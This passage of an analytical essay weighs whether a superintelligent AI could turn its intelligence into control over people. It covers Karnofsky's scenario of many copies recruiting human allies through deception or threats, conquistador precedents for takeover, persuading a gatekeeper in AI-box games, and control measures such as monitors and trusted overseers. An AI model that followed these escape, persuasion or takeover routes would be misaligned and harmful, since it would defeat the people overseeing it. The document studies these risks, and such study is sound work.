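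The Stalin example does not quite fit the formula, because V compares agents in the same environments. Stalin's party and police were part of his environment, so he should be compared with another mind that had them too. But this weakens the argument for control. A system that scores higher than any person might achieve more than Stalin did in his position, yet less from inside a sealed computer than a duller mind with an army. The score is also an average, so a high one does not guarantee success in a particular environment, such as a conversation with a suspicious gatekeeper. The definition supports the claim that more intelligence brings more power when everything else is equal, but a machine's keepers would start with most of the other advantages.

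One of Patel's readers answered that no single person has all the capacities that power requires. A brilliant physicist may be clueless about society, and a head of state may have little idea what technology could do. A machine trained on the right data could understand both society and technology, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such a system would be more dangerous than a brilliant physicist, but it would still need the authority people grant a head of state, or a substitute for it.

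Critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argue that the book equivocates between three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Bostrom's account of runaway self-improvement requires a single quantity, because the growth of intelligence depends on its current level. His list of superpowers depends on the broad set of abilities, since a good planner may be bad at conversation. His claim that a machine could pursue any goal, however absurd, fits a pure planner best, because a mind with every human ability would also ask whether its goals were worth having. The critics conclude that no single conception supports all three claims.

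The best reply is to use the broad conception throughout. A system that outdoes people at almost every cognitive task also outdoes them at AI research, and its research can improve many abilities at once, even if no single quantity lies behind them. Hutter explains that Chalmers needs only a correlation between capacities. If machines can amplify some, the others that go with them should rise too. The history of language models gives this some support, since larger training runs have improved translation, programming and conversation together. Broad ability need not bring good goals, since people with the full range of human abilities have often held on to terrible ones. But this reply makes the premise harder to establish, because skill with people becomes part of what "superintelligence" means, and proofs and programs alone cannot show that a system is superintelligent.

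### Diminishing returns to thought

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues that extra thought helps less the more a problem involves the outside world. More computing power greatly improves theorem proving, coding and chess. But most decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where chance, missing information and new developments limit what anyone can infer. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on the feelings and circumstances that decide it. He argues that a machine cannot overcome this limit by improving its own software, because reflection adds no new facts about the world.

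Heylighen also argues that no computer could ever work out how to remove every obstacle to its goal, because there are too many possible plans. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person, as well as how its precautions interact. Replacing wood with metal to avoid termites, for example, brings a risk of rust. He concludes that takeover scenarios are "astronomically implausible".

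This argument would also rule out human conquerors, none of whom ever made such a list. It shows that a perfect plan is impossible, but a machine needs only a plan good enough to beat opponents who face the same limits. Heylighen explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by learning from human texts which next steps are relevant. A hostile system could do the same. He believes that these models also learn human values, which would steer them away from harmful steps, but that is a claim about such a system's goals rather than its abilities.

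The argument from missing information is stronger, but diminishing returns in accuracy do not always mean diminishing returns in results. A trader who is right 52% of the time rather than 50% predicts only slightly better, but after 10,000 independent bets at even odds, the trader has a more than 99.99% chance of being ahead. Hutter similarly suggests that among very intelligent agents, a tiny lead could decide which ones survive or gain power. However, a small edge cannot add up in this way for a machine that has only one chance to talk to one gatekeeper.

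Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the distance between human performance and the skill ceiling "headroom". She guesses that there is a lot of it, though she thinks it varies by task. In contests there is usually room to do better, because the aim is to stay ahead of the opponent. But when both sides improve, the gains can cancel out. She imagines excellent AI prosecutors facing excellent AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much as before, and advertisements that work very well until people learn to resist them.

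### Intelligence, power and people with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather drop the word "superintelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

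They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. But people would lose control only if capability turned into power and the powerful system then acted against human interests. They think people who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely too much on alignment, the attempt to give systems the right aims. Their proposals include audits, monitoring, giving each system only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

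They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Chess is an exception, since a player with a strong program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, because few require so much fast calculation. At many other tasks, they argue, chance limits performance, and people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

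Self-interest is crucial to the prediction about persuasion. In one set of tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. These results are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The prediction is therefore harder to refute than it first appears, because an experimenter cannot ethically ask people to ruin themselves.

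The prediction about forecasting has held so far, though only just. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, where a score of zero means they did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on another test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute admits that its method of comparing them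 with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time, but the Metaculus tournaments, which had live human opponents, reached a similar result.

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but bots that were still improving would also reach parity as they passed the human level. If people are already near the limit, the bots' scores should level off around zero. If the scores keep climbing, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the room for improvement.

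The comparison with people who use AI is also weak because it assumes that the AI is on their side. If strategy resembles chess, people would do best by accepting the machine's suggestions, and if the machine had its own aims, they would be approving an opponent's moves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests, as a defence, letting simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but less reliable ones. This works only if the gap in capability between the trusted systems and the distrusted one stays small enough for the overseers to notice what matters.

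In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework but says a future discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI, could overturn it. He ends by envisioning human and AI "co-superintelligence".

### Many services or many copies

Most human power belongs to groups, but the argument that a superintelligence could take control usually compares one machine mind with one human mind. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might spend a whole day getting a pot of water, with an average American today, who can get drinks from overseas. The American can do more because of what other people have discovered and shared. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace therefore doubts that a system somewhat smarter than a person could quickly build better weapons than a whole society.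 But she also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so her point counts more against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks AI should be compared with people who have AI tools. An AI artist of 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist with the AI tools of 2022. An independent system still has some advantages, because it can make every part of a task serve the final goal and loses no time operating a tool. She expects these advantages to matter little for large, slow projects and more for fast ones, including rapid interaction with people. In a live conversation, then, a person with a tool might do noticeably worse than an AI acting alone.

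Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a model with no central mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or testing a program. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing better AI, without any one system pursuing long-term plans of its own. In such a world, superhuman persuasion might be a service that writes speeches on request, and the danger would come from customers who could use it to do great harm.

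The main objection is that customers may prefer a system that takes on a whole job. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes powerful AI as working by itself for hours, days or weeks, like a smart employee, and asking questions when it needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to be constantly tempted to automate larger tasks from end to end, though they think the risks will hold companies back. Patel's model is in between. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

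Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without thinking any better than people do, provided there were enough copies of it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains it can then use the same hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for running one copy:

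10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach billions.

The result depends on the two assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, the number would fall to about 30 million. Amodei expects the hardware of about 2027 to run only millions of copies, but he also expects them to think faster than people. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of human thinking in a year, so the two estimates differ less in total thinking than in number of copies.

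Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. He considers the objection that people could switch off the servers, and replies that the copies could recruit human allies to rent property and hardware for them, using deception, threats or honest promises. This needs persuasion but not superhuman persuasion, since the copies could approach millions of people and find the few willing to help.

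Adding more minds does not reliably make up for the lower quality of each one. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. In the summer forecasting tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them corrects fewer errors than asking a thousand different people. Karnofsky's argument works best for tasks that copies can divide among themselves, such as writing software, looking for security holes or contacting strangers, and less well for a problem that none of them can solve.

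### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence that machines now think better than people in some domain comes from mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, first among November's results. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. In October, an OpenAI model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate solutions unless P = NP.

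Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said it would be time to panic when AI solved major mathematical problems. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, has no patience with people who now say they always expected this and then name a harder test. He is right that these results should change minds about step 1 of the argument for control, because they show that machines can outthink the best specialists in a demanding field.

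Some of the achievement is speed. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Someone reading one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 142 years to finish it. But Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes a later version of 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in about eight months. So the length of the first version doesn't explain why mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

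The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of quality. In his later post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. The machine found an idea that specialists had missed. But a finished proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it, so nobody can say how much the machine relied on good judgement and how much on trying many ideas quickly.

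It is harder to tell how far ahead of people the machines are. Grace pointed out in 2022 that mathematics is unusual in this respect. If several people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, society as a whole can't either, so a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician will surpass everyone at once. A machine can therefore produce a famous proof with a fairly small lead over people.

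VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people working with AI, but by the end Alpöge was contributing much less than Claude.

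It is unclear how much of this ability carries over to other kinds of judgement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that some of it does. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, which he took as a sign that they could produce new insights. But Heylighen treats mathematics as a closed world, and cites early results in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

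Mathematics is a good subject for training because a proof checker gives a model exact feedback on each of millions of attempts. Skill at dealing with people is much harder to train this way. A developer would need about 20,000 conversations to tell reliably whether a new version of a message persuades 52% of listeners rather than 50%, while a single run of the checker shows whether a proof is valid. People also change their minds later, hide what they think and respond differently the second time.

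A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect 20,000 conversations quickly, so the need for data will not protect people from AI that is good at ordinary persuasion. Choosing what to measure is harder. A model trained to get people to agree by the end of a chat may learn to flatter them, or to win agreement that fades by the next day. The argument for control depends most on whether a gatekeeper with a great deal to lose would release a dangerous system, and there are almost no real cases of that decision to learn from.

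## Analogies and games: apes, conquerors, leaders and chess

Without direct evidence, both sides of the debate argue from cases where one party was cleverer, better equipped or more skilled. Humans dominate apes, a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires, and a chess engine beats masters after giving up a rook. Most of these cases bear on only one of the four steps from thinking to control, and often not the one people cite them for.

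### Apes and the growth of human power

The most common analogy is with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans. Chimpanzees are physically strong, so the difference in power seems to come mainly from intelligence. If chimpanzees could have chosen whether to create humans, they should have been careful, and by the same reasoning people should be careful about creating machines more intelligent than themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

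Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", although he shares the worry behind it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. More importantly, in his view, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI and what powers they give it. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

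The mouse example matters because the argument otherwise rests on a single pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, makes this objection and points out that differences in intelligence between other animals usually have little effect. Crows are cleverer than pigeons, and dolphins are cleverer than tuna, but the cleverer species doesn't decide the other's future. Something besides greater intelligence must explain why humans are different.

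The writer David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, thinks human power came from culture. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He says neither these technologies nor the industrial revolution came from a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman probably dates human power too late, because hunter-gatherers with fire, boats and spears had settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. But his main point, which Narayanan and Kapoor also make, still holds. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

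If brains alone gave humans so little, a superior mind will not become powerful just by existing. But a machine could start with our culture instead of spending a hundred thousand years building its own. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, adds that one copy of a system could quickly pass whatever it learned to all the others. It also estimates that a medical program trained on one year of data from Britain's National Health Service would gain the equivalent of fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience.

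This answers Chapman's objection only in part. Machines could absorb human culture quickly, but apes were at a disadvantage because humans had such a culture and they did not, whereas people and machines would start with the same knowledge. Vinding (2020) makes a related point in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, which is that chimpanzees cannot understand human science, while people already have concepts from physics and computing that apply to any future machine. This is only modestly reassuring, since knowing how a chess engine works does not help anyone beat it. Still, to gain the advantage over people that humans have over apes, a machine would have to build up a large body of knowledge that people lack, and much of that would depend on slow physical tests. Thousands of cooperating copies might manage it, most easily in mathematics and software.

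The ape analogy also provides no evidence about persuasion, because people took over the apes' forests with axes, guns and farms, without needing to persuade the apes. It therefore supports the view that persuasion is only one route to control, but does little to support the claim that a superintelligence could persuade people to release it from confinement.

### Small armies and large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) looks for cases where the gap between the two sides was much smaller. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage, had to flee the city in 1520 and conquered it the following year. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor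 at a meeting and gave orders through him. Complete Spanish control took another forty years. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than his.

Kokotajlo, who wrote the post for AI Impacts, attributes these successes to better technology combined with diplomatic and strategic cunning. He guesses that the cunning came from experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had done this before and their opponents had never faced it. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even with only a moderate advantage, little knowledge of the place and constant infighting. An AI would then need neither miraculous weapons nor unlimited powers of persuasion to take over. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them,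 until the advisers become the real rulers.

Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had held their emperor captive and fled the city, and that it killed his local allies too. This is a good answer for the fall of Tenochtitlán, but a weaker one for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, and for the centuries that followed, when the collapse of the native population left few people to resist. Afonso had no help from disease, but he wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading histories of the period has not changed his overall opinion.

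Local allies are a bigger difficulty. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of these warriors resented Aztec rule, so one could also describe the war as a rebellion that the Spanish joined and then took over. Kokotajlo rightly counts winning these allies as part of the conquerors' skill, but that skill lay in exploiting a conflict that already existed. A hostile machine would also find plenty of conflicts to exploit, and would need something to offer one side. The Spanish later broke their treaties and subdued the allies who had won the war for them.

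Critics also think Kokotajlo underrates the weapons. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He may be right, but armies that had never faced a cavalry charge had little time to learn how to stop one, and Portuguese ships and guns gave Afonso an advantage at sea. This equipment was physical, and a program in a data centre would have to acquire its equivalent or find people who already had it.

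Kokotajlo denies picking only convenient cases, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also predicted that he would find a third example from the same period and then found Afonso, but he was looking for a success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico. Florida had no emperor to capture or central government to take over. This suggests that conquest by a small group depends heavily on how the other side is organised.

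None of these conquerors was more intelligent than the people he conquered in anything like the way a superintelligence would be. Their victories are evidence that a small group can gain control, which supports the fourth step of the argument, but they do not show that better thinking is enough. Kokotajlo has to assume that an advantage in intelligence could replace one in experience, and he says only that "perhaps" it could. Persuasion had a limited but important role. Pizarro got a meeting with the emperor by promising peace, information and gifts, and then used force.

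### Cats, emus and heads of state

Critics of the argument also use animal stories. The best known come from Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk the web developer Maciej Ceglowski gave in Zagreb. Global Nerdy's *Maciej Ceglowski’s reassuring arguments* quotes the examples. In one, Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if it refuses, his far greater intelligence does not help. Ceglowski jokes that Albert Einstein, who could use his muscles, would fail too. He also cites the Australian soldiers who tried in the 1930s to wipe out emus that were damaging farms. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

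MIRI answers that Hawking could hire someone to catch the cat, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire people too. It adds that text alone is enough to persuade, pay or blackmail a person, which would not work on a cat. This is a fair reply to the version of the story in which the machine is weak because it lacks a body.

A cat that refuses to get into its carrier is still in its owner's power. The owner decides what it eats, whether it goes outside and whether it can have kittens, and can try again when it is asleep. Ceglowski's story is about getting the cat to do one particular thing at one particular moment, which is much harder than having power over it in general. But besides intelligence, the owner's power depends on doors, vets, shops and a law that treats cats as property, all of which other people provide. In the usual AI story, the more intelligent party is the one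 confined, and the people outside control the doors and the electricity.

The emus' victory did not last. The government later paid bounties, and in 1934 hunters claimed more than 50,000 in six months. MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. This is good reason to expect a superintelligence to win a long contest, but little reason to expect its first attempt to succeed, and if that attempt fails in public, it may not get another.

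In the 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus extends this kind of objection to heads of state. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers. He had dictatorial power and a large intelligence service, but everyone who reported to him had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. Elkus calls this "friction", after the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, and says other people are its greatest source. He adds that in takeover stories only the humans face friction. People also deceive machines, as when Uber and Lyft drivers acted together to make the companies' pricing software raise fares.

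Putin's failure is better evidence about isolated rulers than about intelligence, because nobody claims that he was vastly more intelligent than the Ukrainians. A machine that could compare thousands of independent sources would be harder to fool, though it would still depend on what those sources knew and how many were honest. A failed plan can also do great harm to other people. The invasion did not achieve what Putin planned, but it killed a great many people and left him in office. Elkus accepts that such objections do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios. But they make it unlikely that a plan involving many people would work smoothly, however clever the planner.

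### Leaders who are too clever

Leaders and the groups they lead are all human, so the gap in intelligence between them is small enough to measure. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains his model and reports its first direct test.

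Suppose that intelligence in the group follows a normal distribution, and that the leader is z standard deviations above the average. Let Φ(z) be the share of the group below the leader's level. If only problem-solving mattered, influence would rise with Φ(z), quickly at first and then hardly at all. Simonton assumed, however, that people can follow a leader only if the leader is at most about one standard deviation above them. That leaves the share Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1). He then subtracted the share of people who are cleverer than the leader and can challenge the leader's ideas, 1 − Φ(z). This gives

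influence = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1,

which is greatest at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the best leader is therefore about 18 points above the group's average. A leader three standard deviations above it would be intelligible to only about 2% of the group.

The test used 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, peers and superiors rated how they led. Of these managers, 171 had taken the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general intelligence. Assuming that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, Antonakis and colleagues expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of 124. The ratings peaked at about 120, which was not significantly different from the prediction. The curve was statistically significant at the usual level for seven of ten styles of effective leadership,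 and more weakly for an eighth. Ratings of ineffective leadership did not follow the opposite curve, as the researchers had predicted.

The evidence for the decline at the top comes from only a few people. The managers' scores averaged about 111, and if they were normally distributed, only about ten of the 171 scored above 128. The researchers checked for outliers and still found the curve. But Simonton was testing his own theory, and other groups need to repeat the result with a larger number of very intelligent leaders.

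The study also measured how people saw their leaders, not what the leaders achieved. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* cites earlier research in which groups with smarter leaders did better by objective measures. Antonakis and colleagues point to American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates strongly (0.55) with historians' ratings of their performance, even though the brightest won by the narrowest margins. Perceptions still matter a good deal to the argument about control, because a gatekeeper acts on them.

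The model should not be applied to a superintelligence, because it assumes that leaders do not simplify their speech. A leader who simplified might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A machine chatting privately with each person can use a different vocabulary for each, and no one sees what it wrote to the others. Antonakis and colleagues say that if simplified messages won over everyone, comprehension would cease to matter and the original curve, Φ(z), would apply. Influence would then never fall as intelligence rose.

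Even that version gives little support to the idea of unlimited persuasion. A leader three standard deviations above the average is already cleverer than 99.9% of the group, so a much greater mind could gain only the remaining 0.1%. The model is too simple for this figure to be reliable, since it leaves out lying, bribery and any other methods a more capable mind might think of, as well as the suspicion people may feel towards a speaker they know to be far cleverer than they are.

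### Chess with a piece missing

Chess at odds measures how far skill can make up for missing resources. The stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, and the rules are otherwise normal. Players long assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, now has versions trained for such games. The project has published results in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the engine's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess.

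| Human side | Engine plays without | Time for each player | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
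| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

Nakamura also drew a match in which the engine started without its queen, though with even less time on the clock. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win at least ten games and come out ahead overall against an engine missing both knights, with three minutes for each side (*Leela odds challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

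The Jerusalem event is the most informative because the players had plenty of time and could win prize money. The engine moved at blitz speed and ran on home computers, one of which handled up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. The result is more impressive because many of the players were teenagers whose official ratings probably lagged behind their real strength. An extra rook was still enough to win for players who made almost no mistakes. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by the website Lichess, and some players lost with 92%.

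The engine does not simply play the best moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, creating and keeping up tension matters much more, even if the engine has to sacrifice more pawns. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random protects a player from being outguessed, but someone who knows an opponent's habits can win more by exploiting them. Kaufman adds that the engine avoids even exchanges because being behind nine pieces to eight is better than being behind five to four, which holds against computers too. Here, better modelling of the opponent does lead to better results. But the model is crude, because the engine assumes its opponent is strong enough to score 50%, so it sometimes accepts an early draw against a weaker player it would probably have beaten.

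More time helps the humans a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, its engine performs about 600 rating points worse against people playing slow chess than against people playing blitz. Most of the engine's wins in Jerusalem came from complicated tactics that masters can usually spot if they have long enough. The project estimates that in slow chess, the engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. If ratings work as usual in such games, a 2700-rated grandmaster with an extra rook and enough time should score about 85%. This is a reason for a gatekeeper to refuse to decide anything quickly.

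These games show that a large advantage in skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in resources, and that experts underestimated how large a disadvantage it could overcome. But skill cannot make up for every disadvantage. A player with only a king cannot win, however good the moves, and a machine with no access to anything outside its box may be closer to that position than to being a rook down. The rules of chess also help the engine, because its opponent has to answer every move, cannot leave the board without losing and may not ask for help. The organisers in Jerusalem ruled out cheating, but if the players had been allowed to consult an ordinary chess engine, the extra rook would have won them nearly every game.

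Another difference is practice, since the odds engines had played over a million games by December 2025, all under the same rules. A machine dealing with a gatekeeper would also have incomplete information, unlike a chess engine. It might not know who else was watching, or whether the gatekeeper had already decided to switch it off.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's role-plays come closest to the situation in question but are the weakest evidence of all. Yudkowsky played the AI. The gatekeeper agreed to keep talking for at least two hours and would win by not letting the AI out. In the first game, Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 if the AI stayed in. After he won two games in 2002, other people offered to bet thousands of dollars that he could not persuade them. He later wrote on LessWrong that he played three more games on those terms, won the first, lost the other two and then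 stopped.

That makes three wins in five games. If the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. He won both of the early games and only one of the later three, which had higher stakes. This is weak evidence that higher stakes made people more resistant, because three wins scattered at random over five games would include both of the first two 30% of the time.

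The gatekeepers were also self-selected. They knew of Yudkowsky, cared enough about the question to volunteer, and may have been unusually willing to take his arguments seriously. But they had already said they would not let the AI out, while most people have never had reason to consider the question. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Because the players kept the conversations secret, outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost, or whether it would have worked on someone who believed they were talking to a real and dangerous machine.

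The wins refute the claim that no words could make a determined gatekeeper give in, at least when the gatekeeper has only money and pride to lose. A human achieved them, so if they were sound, they would also show that persuading a gatekeeper does not require superintelligence. A better test would recruit gatekeepers at random, fix the number of games in advance and publish every transcript, including those where the AI player lost.

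## How far human behaviour can be predicted and steered

The person playing the AI in Yudkowsky's game has to guess how the gatekeeper will react to each message. According to step 2 of the argument for control, a superintelligence would guess far better than a human player because it would have a better model of the gatekeeper. How much better depends on how predictable people are, and some researchers think that chaos makes part of human behaviour impossible for any intelligence to predict.

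### Twelve bounces

A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified pinball machine, in which a ball bounces without friction between three fixed disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbours is 5 cm. Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they reach the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R apart, so each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least

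2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

Suppose two balls start an atom's width apart, about 10^−10 metres, and each bounce off a disk multiplies the gap between them by 5. After 12 bounces they are 2.4 cm apart, and when one hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Placing a ball more precisely than that wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics would make its speed less certain. So no one, however intelligent, can foresee the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

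Better instruments extend predictions only a little. A pinball player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a micrometre loses track of it after about eight bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely, which is the atomic limit, adds only about four more bounces (log(1000)/log(5)), because each bounce multiplies the error by about five. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that in chaotic systems generally, the length of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

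Good pinball players beat bad ones even though the ball's path is chaotic in some parts of the board. Professionals keep the ball away from those parts by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. A persuader could similarly rely on a person's habits, duties and known wishes, and avoid whatever is hard to predict.

### From pinball to people

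The calculation proves that some very simple systems are unpredictable to any forecaster. It applies to a gatekeeper only if their brain amplifies tiny uncertainties and the amplified differences affect the decision that matters.

According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and uncertainty about their activity typically grows on a timescale of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in the brain as a whole.

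The second condition is much more doubtful. Someone who has ordered the same coffee every morning for ten years will probably order it tomorrow, whatever individual neurons do overnight. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or that their chaos may have stable averages, as the weather does. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains are similar. A machine lacks that advantage, but a language model was trained on millions of people's descriptions of their reasons, and may have learned many of the same regularities from them.

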